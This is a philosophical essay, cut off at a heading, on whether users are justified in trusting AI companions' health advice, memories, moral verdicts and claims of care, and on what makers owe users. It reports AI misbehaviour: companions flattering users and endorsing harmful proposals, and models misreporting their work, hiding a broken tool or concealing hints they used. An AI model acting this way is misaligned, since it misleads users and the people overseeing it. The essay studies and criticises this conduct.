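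The extra errors would probably be more common when Ana is sad or has stated a false belief, since warmth reduced accuracy most in those cases in Ibrahim and colleagues' tests. If she asks Leo on a bad evening to confirm that ibuprofen is fine with her tablets, she may be both sad and mistaken, and a false answer would match what she already believes.

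## For which claims and which users is trust justified?

Ana could reasonably believe one of Leo's four statements and doubt another. The table shows what each main theory implies about whether she is justified in believing each statement. The non-reductionist column assumes that people's default right to believe one another extends to companions, which Burge's argument does not establish.

| Leo's statement | Reductionism | Non-reductionism | Assurance view |
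|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Ibuprofen is safe with her tablets | Only with evidence that Leo is right about drug interactions | Yes, unless she has a reason for doubt, such as having suggested the answer | Only if Leo's maker stands behind such answers |
| (b) She said in March that her sister had apologised | Only if Leo's earlier recollections have matched the chat log | Yes, unless she remembers otherwise | Only if the maker vouches for Leo's memory |
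| (c) She was right to leave her job | No, because she cannot check such verdicts | Not once she knows that companions tend to agree with users | No, because nobody answers for the verdict |
| (d) It cares about her and would never mislead her | No, because her only evidence is Leo's word | Doubtful, because she knows that its maker profits when she stays | No, because Leo loses nothing if it is false |

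### The answer about ibuprofen

Reductionists want evidence of accuracy for (a), and there is now a good deal of it for the leading general assistants. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI's report on its own product, says that physicians rated health answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, a free model, above answers that other physicians had written with unlimited time and internet access. An outside comparison, *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (Vishwanath, 2026), found that three general models beat two specialised medical tools, including on 100 real questions from physicians. According to the medical publisher JMIR, the maker of one of those tools has demanded a retraction, alleging an undisclosed conflict of interest and serious flaws in the method.

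Models seem to be worse at judging how urgently someone needs care. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models on 60 written cases. Their advice fell within the accepted range 79% to 84% of the time, depending on the test format. An earlier study had reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health feature, underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. On the four cases behind that figure, the six models underestimated the urgency 17% of the time in the original multiple-choice format and 50% of the time in free prose. But all the prose answers scored as underestimates told the patient to get care the same day, when the right answer was to go to an emergency department immediately.

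An average can also hide big differences between tasks. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 94% of the safety tests but only 36% of those on judging urgency. The user's wording matters too. *SIM-UT* (2026) found that medical chatbots softened their advice when a simulated user played down a symptom without adding new information. In a Kenyan deployment, the advice initially held firm in only two of nine such scenarios. After developers changed the instructions and the surrounding software, the versions built on ChatGPT and MedGemma held firm in all nine. Ana would similarly be playing down her painkiller use if she told Leo that she only takes the odd ibuprofen.

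Leo also differs from the systems in most of these tests. *Challenges of Auditing* (Pu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) put 50 health questions to the same GPT models through the ChatGPT website and through the programming interface that researchers normally use. The answers differed clearly in length, formatting and how often they asked for more information, but only slightly in medical content. Tests through the programming interface are therefore a fair guide to the medical content a new ChatGPT user gets, but a poorer guide to Leo, because the study used no memory, earlier conversation or custom instructions.

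There is some evidence that companion apps do worse than general assistants. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* tested 25 chatbots with simulated teenagers in health crises. The companions did worse on all five measures, including recognising when someone needed a professional, according to Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*.

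Ana's own monitoring probably adds little. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave medical scenarios to 1,298 British adults, most of whom had help from a 2024 model. The models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 35%, partly because they left out symptoms. Users were also poor at sorting good suggestions from bad ones. Of the conditions the models mentioned in conversation, 34% were correct, compared with 39% of those the users finally listed. Models have improved a great deal since, but that doesn't make users better at sorting. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians saw clear differences in quality between models' health answers, while ten laypeople rated all the models favourably.

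Someone who asks a leading assistant a neutral question about two common drugs therefore has fairly good grounds for believing the answer, if she has some reason to trust the testers. Ana doesn't have those grounds for believing Leo, and she can easily ask a pharmacist.

### What Ana said in March

Whether trust is justified for (b) depends on how well Leo's memory works. Before the software can search its store, it has to extract statements about the user from the conversation, and update or delete them as new information comes in. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of how both steps can fail. One user says that she has become fascinated by parrots and is reconsidering her old dislike of them, but the system stores "Dislikes parrots". Another says that his health has worsened to "Poor", but the system keeps an older entry that says "Good". In a third conversation,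 the assistant recalls that the user's friends Linda and Mark supported her. She replies that it was Linda and Joseph, but the system stores Mark.

Chen and colleagues found that errors tend to build up during extraction and updating and carry over into the answers. Other errors come from filling gaps. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) notes that a system may guess a missing detail, such as the time of an event.

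The entry about Mark should worry Ana most, because the assistant introduced the mistake. Suppose Leo once consoled her by saying that at least her sister had said sorry, and Ana was too tired to correct it. The software might store the apology as a fact about her life, and months later Leo, relying on that record, could tell Ana that she had mentioned it.

A diary is a better source in this respect. If Ana wrote in March that her sister had apologised, the entry is still in her own words. She may have misunderstood her sister, but no mistakes have been added since. She can also read the rest of the page to see what mood she was in. With Leo, a program decided what to keep, may have rewritten it, and chose which entries to bring up. If the app lets her open the original March conversation, she can use that log much like a diary and doesn't have to rely on what Leo says.

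Ana's own memory is also evidence. People usually remember an apology they had waited for, so if she has no memory of one, she has a reason to doubt (b). She has less reason to doubt Leo when it reminds her of the name of a restaurant she mentioned, since people easily forget such things. If Leo's recollections have usually been right, she can reasonably take its word about the restaurant, where a mistake would matter little, but she should look at the log before she rings her sister to thank her.

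### Whether she was right to leave her job

Claim (c) is partly about Ana's own good and partly moral, for example if she left colleagues to do her work. Philosophers disagree about whether people should take anyone's word on moral matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a friend who tells you about a taco truck. Nobody disputes that you can learn from her that the truck is open, but it is far less clear that you can learn just from her say-so that eating its carne asada is wrong.

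The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* calls the two sides of the debate over moral testimony pessimists and optimists. Some pessimists think that testimony cannot give anyone moral knowledge. Others think that something is wrong with relying on it even if it can. Alison Hills, a pessimist, argues that a good person needs to understand why an act is right, and that being told that it is right doesn't provide this understanding. Sarah McGrath points out that anyone can test a weather forecaster by looking out of the window, but testing a moral adviser seems to require already knowing the moral answers.

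Optimists see no special problem with relying on other people's moral judgment. Paulina Sliwa points out that people sensibly ask for moral advice all the time, often because they are too involved to judge fairly. David Enoch argues that refusing to defer to someone who is more likely to be right puts other people at greater risk of being wronged.

The optimists' arguments are persuasive for Maya, but they depend on the adviser being better placed to judge, and Leo isn't, because it has heard only Ana's side. Its verdict supports at most the claim that she was right to leave if things were as she described them. To conclude (c), she also needs to know that her description was fair, and Leo has no independent information about that. So an optimist about moral testimony should still reject Leo's verdict.

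Companions may also be too quick to approve of users' proposals. *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* reports a small pilot study in which simulated teenagers put six harmful proposals to each of ten chatbots. The two companions endorsed 58% of these proposals on average, and the eight bots acting as therapists endorsed 25%.

Leo could still help Ana think. If it asks whether she would have stayed under a different manager, she can answer from her own experience, and what she learns doesn't depend on Leo's authority. A pessimist like Hills could welcome this, since it may improve Ana's understanding. But Leo can still mislead her by raising only the considerations that favour leaving.

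### Whether Leo would mislead her

Claim (d) combines a report about Leo's present state (that it cares) with a prediction about its behaviour. Researchers have studied both kinds of self-report in language models.

One way to test a model's reports about itself is to alter its internal activity and see whether the reports change. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a report must depend on the state it describes to count as introspection. Being true isn't enough, since a model may correctly call itself a transformer-based language model only because it was trained to. The researchers therefore added the activity pattern associated with a particular concept and tested whether the model could identify the concept. Models sometimes reported such changes accurately, but not consistently. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026)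 kept the visible text the same while altering the activity at different positions. It identified internal components that affect whether a model reports a change and where it says the change occurred.

Some self-reports depend on internal states, but *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found that a state can change what a model does without showing up in what it reports. The researchers gave models an artificial "pain" state that altered their behaviour. They could train a model to name the state without error, but models not trained this way reported it at most 2.2 percentage points more often than in comparison runs, however they were asked. *Don't Ask* (2026) found that asking models to rate their states on a numerical scale disturbs those states.

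The second half of (d) depends more on whether models can predict their own behaviour. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could. But *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) warns that apparent self-knowledge may not require real internal access. In a study of judgements about language, for example, similarity between models largely explained the advantage. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence mixed and describes experiments in which models used hints planted in a question but mentioned them in only a minority of their written reasoning. Similarly, in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments of the 1970s, people confidently explained their choices with reasons that had not caused them.

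None of this research shows that a model can tell whether it cares about someone. Even perfect knowledge of its present state would not justify saying "never", because that word also covers questions Ana hasn't asked yet and versions of Leo that its maker hasn't released.

Leo's claim "I would never mislead you" also can't be evidence for itself. Thomas Reid thought it ridiculous to settle whether a man is honest by taking his own word for it. Ana has reason to believe the claim only if she already has reason to think Leo is honest, and in that case it adds almost nothing. Otherwise it gives her no reason to believe Leo, because a misleading companion could say the same thing. Leo's maker may even have written the words into its persona.

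Outside tests can provide better evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often models misrepresented their work in coding tasks, for instance by claiming to have checked something they hadn't. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did this four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Sol also failed to disclose that a search tool was broken ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty, so the rates in normal use should be lower. Tests like these could give Ana reason to think one model is more honest than another, but they don't support the claim that either is never dishonest.

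### Children

Fricker answers the objection about three-year-olds and their parents by saying that children who are still developing don't need positive reasons to believe what they are told. Taken literally, this exemption would also cover a small child who believes an AI companion, because it depends on the hearer's age, not the speaker.

The case for the exemption is much weaker for an AI companion. A child has to trust the people who raise her, but she doesn't have to trust an app. Her parents also usually want her to know the truth, and they are around to correct her mistakes.

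Companies also sell children's encyclopedias, so the fact that a company sells the companion can't be the whole objection to trusting it. But an editor has read every page of the encyclopedia and a parent can look through it first, while nobody reads a companion's replies before the child does. If her parents have chosen a well-tested system and sit with her while she uses it, trusting it may be a reasonable extension of trusting them. That doesn't apply to a child who talks to a companion alone. On Lackey's hybrid view, the companion would have to be reliable in either case.

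Many users are also well past the age Fricker had in mind. Even young children are selective about whom they believe. In a standard experiment, a child watches one person name familiar objects correctly and another name them wrongly. Each person then gives a different name for an object the child has never seen, and children of about four tend to accept the name from the person who was right before. Tong, Wang and Danovitch combined many such studies in 2020 and found, according to *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025), that signs of knowledge increasingly outweigh social signs as children get older.

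Danovitch and Alzahabi, cited in *Ask Me Anything* (2025), found that children are selective about trusting machines too. In a 2024 experiment by Stower and colleagues, children trusted a robot over a human. Another study, cited in *A race to belief* (2025), found that younger children trusted an inaccurate human more than an inaccurate robot, while older children did not.

Children who decide whom to trust by whether a speaker names familiar objects correctly could be misled by a companion. It will reliably name a cup or a giraffe, but that is little evidence that it is right about medicines or a quarrel with a friend. Younger children also give more weight than older children do to social signs such as friendliness, and a companion shows many of these.

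*How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) had students build their own chatbots. Students aged 10 to 13 trusted their chatbots more than the quality of the designs warranted, while students aged 14 to 18 showed trust that matched quality more closely. The two groups worked in different settings, so age may not explain the difference. Still, a rule that treats everyone under 18 alike, as a law protecting minors might, would not account for this difference.

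### Lonely and distressed adults

Some adults are temporarily unable to monitor what they hear. Suppose Tom's wife died last week and he has barely slept. His chest feels tight, and he asks his companion whether it is just grief. It says yes. Warm models make more mistakes when users express sadness, and Tom is in no state to notice one. Nobody would blame him for believing the answer, but that doesn't settle whether his belief is justified.

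One can argue that Tom's belief is justified if being unjustified means breaking a rule about how to form beliefs. Nobody has to follow a rule he can't follow, so Tom would have done nothing wrong. William Alston rejected this view of justification. He described someone from an isolated community who accepts its traditions because he has never met any alternative. Such a person may have done all that anyone could expect of him and still have poor grounds for what he believes.

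Alston's distinction between justified and blameless belief seems right for Tom. Calling a belief justified suggests that it is reasonable to act on it, but it would be a bad idea for Tom to stay at home because of what his companion told him. Whether he deserves reproach is a separate question. A reliabilist can therefore say that Tom is blameless but that his belief is unjustified if companions are often wrong in such conversations. A non-reductionist who requires monitoring can agree, since Tom would not have noticed signs of a mistake. On Burge's view, Tom may still be entitled to his belief, because he is unable to use any reasons there may be to doubt it.

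Loneliness is different, because a lonely person can usually think as clearly as anyone else but lacks people who might contradict the companion. If Ana's only confidant were Leo, she would never hear Maya say that the employer had offered her a transfer. She would have fewer defeaters than a woman with many friends, so a simple non-reductionist would have to say that she is at least as justified in believing (c). It seems odd that isolation could protect a belief.

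Non-reductionists can reply that doubts a person ought to have also count against justification, as they do for the landlord who leaves the gas inspector's letter unopened. This helps if the lonely user ignores evidence she already has against what her companion tells her, but not if the evidence never reaches her. A reliabilist can more easily explain the difference between her and a user with well-informed friends. Believing whatever nobody around you disputes is fairly reliable if you have such friends, and much less reliable if you talk only to a companion that tends to agree with you.

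## Which signals of reliability help users judge a companion?

If a user has nobody to contradict her companion, any warning that an answer is doubtful has to come from the companion or from the app around it. Such a signal helps only if it varies with the truth of the answer, the user notices it, and it changes what she believes.

Suppose Leo gives Ana 100 answers, of which 80 are true. It adds "I'm not sure" to 12 of the 20 false ones and to 8 of the 80 true ones. Of the 20 answers with the warning, 12 are false, so Ana should doubt them. Of the 80 without it, 72 are true, so she can be 90% confident in those, up from 80%. If Leo had added the warning to every answer, or to 20 answers at random, it would not have helped her tell true answers from false ones.

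Leo may sound just as kind and fluent when it is wrong, so warmth and fluency can fail to help users tell right answers from wrong ones. A fixed disclaimer doesn't help them do this either, because it appears under every answer.

### Stated confidence

If a companion says how sure it is, that helps users only if the companion is well calibrated, meaning that the confidence it expresses matches how often it is right. For example, about 80 of every 100 answers it gives at 80% confidence should be right.

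To measure calibration, researchers sort a model's answers into groups by confidence and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (*n* / *N*) × |accuracy − confidence|,

where *n* is the number of answers in a group and *N* is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 45 of them right, which is 75%. It gives another 40 at 60% confidence and gets 24 right, which is 60%. The gaps are 15 points and zero, so the error is 0.6 × 15, or 9 points.

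A source can be perfectly calibrated and still not help users tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If 80% of Leo's answers are right and it says "80% sure" every time, its calibration error is zero, but its stated confidence gives Ana no reason to trust one answer more than another. Researchers also measure discrimination, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

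A language model gives each possible next word a probability, a measure of confidence that users never see. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared these internal probabilities with the confidence expressed in the models' answers, testing 23 small and medium-sized open models in seven languages. On multiple-choice questions, the internal probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by phrases such as "probably" and then by stated percentages. The stated percentages were sometimes below 25% on four-option questions, where a blind guess would be right 25% of the time.

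Larger models were better calibrated, so a companion that runs on a leading model may do better than these models. On open questions, which are more like the ones Ana asks, the internal probabilities lost their advantage and reflected how natural the wording was more than how likely the answer was to be true.

A model's persona can also change how sure it sounds. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) had three models answer as an expert or a layman, or as people of different ages, genders and races. The models' stated confidence followed stereotypes about these people, but the accuracy of their answers stayed the same. Leo's persona could likewise make it sound more or less sure without affecting how often it is right.

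*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes Jackson and colleagues' finding that models are less likely to explain probabilities when a situation is more severe or the user sounds anxious. If companions do the same, Ana would get less information about risk when she is more worried.

### How people respond to expressed doubt

People respond to doubt when a model expresses it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 Americans answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o and asked how likely each answer was to be right. When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, they scored only about 0.6 on discrimination, a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78, so it contained information about their reliability that their wording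 didn't convey.

The researchers then had the models begin with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Participants' confidence fell clearly at each step. Participants were also more confident when explanations were longer, although the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. These models are now several generations old, but people probably still read "I am not sure" much the same way.

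However, the matched wording did not make participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Most of them didn't know the subjects, so they could tell that the model might be wrong but not which answer was right. Similarly, if Leo said it was unsure about ibuprofen, Ana still wouldn't know the right answer. The warning would help her mainly by prompting her to ask a pharmacist.

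Some evidence suggests that users check a chatbot's claims more often when it expresses doubt. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites one study in which cues such as "I'm not sure" made users more likely to verify information themselves, and another in which first-person expressions of doubt made them rely less on wrong answers. The link looks weaker in real conversations. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a chatbot's checkable claim. The ratio of users who asked for evidence or confirmation to users who carried on was about 10% higher when the chatbot had expressed uncertainty. The wording may not have caused this difference, since chatbots may express doubt on subjects that users would have questioned anyway.

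*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) suggests that hedging right answers can make people less likely to accept them. In one experiment, the researchers knew which answers were wrong and hedged all of those and no others. People's acceptance of the wrong answers fell from 59% to 34%, and their acceptance of right answers hardly changed. When the model's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, 69% of them fell on wrong answers. Acceptance of the wrong answers it hedged fell from 57% to 41%, while acceptance of the right answers it hedged fell from 87% to 49%. The numbers were small and none of the differences with the model's own hedges was statistically significant, but the pattern is what one would expect from a less accurate signal.

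Hedges are also vague. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers for the lowest and highest confidence that a phrase could express. The average range in English was 23 percentage points wide. Italian and Hindi speakers interpreted very low-confidence phrases as more confident than English speakers did, and Japanese speakers interpreted high-confidence phrases as less confident. Developers can account for some of this. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) matches a model's confidence to phrases according to how people usually interpret them.

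Percentages express confidence more exactly than words do. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes that in research on earlier AI systems, percentages helped people make better decisions and calibrate their trust, though people can find them hard to interpret.

### Declining to answer

A companion can also say that it doesn't know. Ana could hardly overlook that, and it would leave her with no claim to believe. This signal also passes the first test if the companion declines to answer mainly when its answer would have been wrong.

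Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often they guess instead of admitting that they don't know. Its test asks hard factual questions in fields such as health, law and business. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A rate of 50% means that a model gave a wrong answer in half of the cases where it failed to give the right one, not that half of all its answers were wrong.

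Leading models differ widely on this measure. On 28 October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. On 17 November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which therefore guessed more often than the GPT-6 Astra it replaced.

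For three of these models, the firm's published scores make it possible to work out what happens on 100 questions. The figures are rounded.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Share of right answers among right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 79% |

Claude Opus 5.5 gave the most right answers, but a definite answer from either Gemini model was more likely to be true. The seven extra right answers that Opus gave over Carbon might be worth the 12 extra wrong ones in a quiz, but not when the question is about tablets. Models can improve quickly at this kind of test. In November 2025, even the best models gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones on an earlier version (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

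When a model declines some questions, users have more reason to believe the answers it does give, but they may not realise this. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants did not take an AI's occasional refusals as a sign that it was more confident in its definite answers. Users who think this way would know not to rely on a refusal, but could still underrate the other answers.

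A companion may guess more than the model it runs on, for example if its maker gave it a persona that always has an answer.

### Citations

A link lets the user check a claim against something other than the companion, which a mere mention of an authority doesn't. A chatbot can write "doctors say it's fine" as easily about a dangerous combination of drugs as about a harmless one. Chatbots also mention authorities far more often than they give links. Biswas and Lin found that 31.9% of the chatbot replies in their sample invoked research, experts, reports or some other outside authority, while 1.33% contained a web address. Their software sometimes mistook other language for a mention of authority, and after allowing for that, they estimated about 16 mentions for every web address. Some links may also have been lost when the conversations were saved, so the true ratio could be lower.

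A real link can mislead as well. Biswas and Lin cite research finding that pages linked by AI search tools did not reliably support the claims beside them, and other work finding that citations increased trust even when the support was weak. Access to sources may also help people spot wrong answers, but only if they check them. The conversations that Biswas and Lin analysed don't show whether anyone clicked the links, and most participants in Degachi and colleagues' experiment opened none. An unopened link can still make an answer more convincing without helping the user judge whether it is true.

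In 28.7% of the exchanges that Biswas and Lin studied, the user asked for support for the answer or disputed it. Such challenges may not help users much in judging a companion, because a question like "Are you sure?" is answered by the same system that made the claim.

Citations could help Ana with two of Leo's four statements. A link to the NHS page on ibuprofen would have led her to the warning that Leo left out. Leo could also show her the original messages from March so that she could check the claim about her sister's apology. A citation could not show that she was right to leave her job.

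### Disclaimers

Many chatbots display a warning that they can make mistakes. Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues tested a similar warning in *AI talking science* (Journal of Science Communication, 2026). They asked 508 people in Germany to imagine that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen with nanoparticles, and showed them a conversation about this with an invented chatbot called ChatAI. Half of them first read that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its information might be poor.

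The warning did not significantly affect how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but the difference was below the minimum the researchers had set in advance as meaningful. People's existing attitudes to chatbots made far more difference. Many participants missed the warning (55% failed a question about it afterwards), but excluding them did not substantially change the result.

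So the disclaimer did poorly both at getting noticed and at lowering belief. Even if it had worked, it would not have helped these participants, because everything ChatAI told them was correct. A general warning can at best lower belief in all answers equally, which helps only people who trust a chatbot too much overall. Greussing and colleagues suggest that more specific warnings might work better. With a warning such as "This answer doesn't allow for kidney problems", Ana would know what to ask the pharmacist, and the chatbot could show it only with answers it applied to.

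Participants in the study read a single conversation, supposedly someone else's, whereas Ana has seen the line under Leo's messages every night for six months and has probably stopped reading it.

### Reminders that a companion is not human

Some apps periodically remind users that they are talking to a machine, and some laws require this. Like a disclaimer, the reminder is the same whether the last answer was true or false. The reminder is more relevant to (d), Leo's claim to care about her, because that claim depends on what Leo is.

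The evidence on such reminders is mostly indirect. One point in their favour is that knowing a source is a machine can lower trust. In a second experiment, Greussing and colleagues gave 1,059 people the same information about sunscreen, telling some that it came from a scientist and others that it came from a chatbot. The scientist scored 5.6 out of 7 for trustworthiness and the chatbot 5.1. But both groups knew their source from the start, so the experiment doesn't show how a reminder would affect someone who already knows they are talking to a chatbot.

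Most companion users know that they are talking to software but are unsure what this implies. *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026) reports interviews with 25 users of AI companions, some of whom were unsure whether the AI had agency or could feel. The message "I am an AI" does not resolve that uncertainty. Resolving it might not make people more careful about facts anyway, since people in Colombatto and colleagues' experiment who saw ChatGPT as possibly conscious did not take more of its advice.

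Reminders could also hurt lonely users. If Ana had nobody else to talk to and Leo interrupted her account of a bad day to say that it was not a person, she might feel rejected and be no closer to finding anyone else. People sometimes tell a machine things because it can't think less of them, so a reminder might instead lead them to confide more. Both effects are conjectures. To test them, researchers would have to give reminders to some long-term users but not others, then measure loneliness and belief separately.

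### Doubt in a friend's voice

Apart from the interviews, the evidence on all these signals comes from assistants and mock chatbots, mostly in short sessions on factual questions. The interviews involved companions but didn't test a signal. It is therefore unclear whether expressions of doubt still help users judge a companion they have known for months.

Friends hedge out of tact as well as doubt. Maya might say "I think maybe you were a bit hard on her" when she is certain of it. If Leo imitates this habit, its hedges become harder to interpret. In the example at the start, 60% of the answers with a warning were false. Suppose Leo also softened 30% of its other answers, true and false alike, to be gentle, and Ana couldn't tell the two kinds of hedge apart. Only about 33% of its hedged answers would then be false. Its unhedged answers would still be 90% true, but there would be fewer of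 them.

A companion can avoid this by being gentle with Ana and exact about what it knows. For example, Leo could say that it hates to think of her in pain tonight, but that it doesn't know whether ibuprofen is safe with her tablets and she should ring a pharmacist first. Shi and colleagues' experiments with warm models suggest that tone and content can be separated to some extent.

A companion can also express doubt conversationally. *MetaFaith* (2025) includes instructions for models to use phrases such as "I guess", but only where they match the model's actual confidence. That condition is hard to meet, because a model that has learned to sound casual may say "I guess" regardless of its confidence.

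Users may still find some kinds of doubt disrespectful, as Naveed and Fain's participants did when the accuracy-first chatbot discussed their opinions on policy. But "I don't know much about medicines" is easier to hear from a friend than "I don't think you've thought this through", so Leo will probably seem warmer when it doubts its own knowledge than when it doubts Ana's judgement.

Even about her job, Leo could question its own verdict without criticising her, by saying it has heard only her side. That caveat would apply to every verdict Leo gave on her life, so it couldn't help her tell the good ones from the bad, but it would give her a reason to ask Maya.

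## What do the makers of companions owe their users?

Leo's maker decides which model Leo runs on, whether Leo expresses doubt and whether anyone tests its answers about medicines. Ana controls none of this and can see very little of it. She may feel that someone owes her care in return for her trust, but it is not obvious whether Leo, the company or both could owe it.

### Can a system owe anything?

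Most philosophers think that being trustworthy takes more than being reliable. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Simion and Kelp 2023) discusses two accounts of what else is needed. For Annette Baier, a trustworthy person keeps her commitments out of goodwill towards the person trusting her, which excludes Leo if Leo has no goodwill. Katherine Hawley's account doesn't depend on motives. She thinks trustworthy people avoid unfulfilled commitments by taking on only what they are competent to do and then doing it. Machines don't literally commit to anything, but one could treat what a machine is designed to do as its commitments.

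Simion and Kelp object that designs can be bad. Suppose a company designs a cancer-diagnosis system to crash whenever it encounters a common type of tumour. It works as its designers intended, but it is plainly less trustworthy than one that recognises the tumour.

On their own account, an AI is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to meet its obligations, which come from its functions. Its design function is what its designers meant it to do. It may also have an etiological function, which is what things of its kind have successfully done in the past that benefited people and helps explain why they still exist. Pumping blood is the heart's function for a similar reason. If the two functions conflict, the etiological one takes priority. Diagnostic systems exist because they find tumours, so the one that crashes fails to meet its obligations.

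This account's implications for Leo are less clear. If companions exist because they comfort people, Leo could do its job well while being wrong about ibuprofen. But Simion and Kelp also hold that the practice of telling people things persists because it has given hearers knowledge, so it malfunctions when speakers don't know what they are talking about. If Leo takes part in that practice, its answers about medicines should meet the same standard. Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, thinks the account works for diagnostic systems, whose function is to represent something, but doubts that it extends straightforwardly to AI with other functions. Comforting people seems to be one of those functions.

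Even if Leo has obligations in this sense, they are standards it can fail to meet, as a blunt knife does, and it can't be held accountable for failing. Testing Leo, warning Ana and compensating her if she comes to harm are jobs for people and companies, who can be held accountable. *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023), a reply to Simion and Kelp, requires both that the technology be reliable and that the other agents involved be trustworthy. It seems right that Leo should have to meet the standard and that its maker should have to ensure it does.

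A companion may have more than one maker. Often one company trains the model and another adds the persona and the memory. The first company can measure how often the model is wrong about drug interactions, but only the second can find out whether Leo's persona raises that error rate.

### Inviting reliance

One argument for a duty starts from what makers encourage users to do:

1. Anyone who invites other people to rely on something should take reasonable care that it is safe to rely on.
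2. By presenting a companion as a confidant who remembers users and wants to help them, its maker invites them to rely on what it tells them.
3. So the maker should take reasonable care that this is safe.

A hotel that puts chairs on a balcony should first check the railing, even if it never promises that the balcony is safe. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) draws on a similar principle, that people should be sincere, honest and conscientious when they invite trust by giving testimony or advice, or when others depend on them for knowledge.

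Leo plainly invites Ana to trust it when it assures her that it would never mislead her. A maker might dispute the second step by pointing to a clause in its terms that tells users not to rely on the companion. But such a clause does little to cancel Leo's invitation, just as a notice at reception does not close a balcony that still has chairs on it.

If the maker can't get Leo to answer questions about medicines safely, it can have Leo send users to a pharmacist instead of inviting them to rely on its answers. This follows Hawley's advice not to take on more than one can do. But avoiding commitments isn't enough to be trustworthy. Simion and Kelp imagine a self-driving car that breaks no commitments because it refuses every destination, and nobody would call that car trustworthy. The same is true of a firm that sells a confidant but disclaims everything the confidant says.

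### Weakening a user's monitoring

A maker that leaves users less able to catch mistakes should make up for it, just as a builder who switches off a smoke alarm while sanding the floors should watch for fire until the alarm is back on.

The evidence only partly supports applying this to warmth. Experiments haven't shown that a warm manner makes people check less, though in one experiment it seems to have made people more willing to agree. The case against sycophancy is stronger, because sycophancy produces the errors Ana is least likely to notice.

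The formula for monitoring shows roughly how much a maker would have to do to offset an ingratiating style. In the earlier example, Leo's style doubled Ana's odds of accepting both true and false answers, which lowered the true share of what she accepts from 92% to 89%. To bring it back to 92%, the maker would have to raise Leo's accuracy from 80% to about 85%. If the style instead raised her acceptance rates to 97% for true answers and 60% for false ones, Leo's accuracy would have to reach about 88%. The maker could also make Leo less ingratiating.

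In October 2026, eight American states accused OpenAI of exploiting trust in this way. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, and that this encouraged users to trust it and spend more time with it.

### Holding the evidence

Ana would need weeks to check twenty of Leo's answers in ordinary conversation. Leo's maker could test it on thousands of questions about drug interactions in a day, and the maker knows when it replaces the underlying model.

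A companion's maker should tell users the useful things it knows about the product, just as someone selling a car should tell the buyer that its brakes are worn. Knowing something useful doesn't always create a duty to share it, and a passer-by who knows about the brakes may owe the buyer nothing. But the seller, like the companion's maker, profits from the sale and knows something the buyer can't easily find out.

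If this were the only ground for a duty, a maker could avoid the duty by never testing its product. But the duty to make reliance safe requires testing, because a maker can't otherwise know that a companion is safe to rely on. Once it has the results, it has little excuse for keeping them from users. The results should cover the companion as sold, with its persona and memory, and should be reported separately for each subject.

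### What Marchal and colleagues propose

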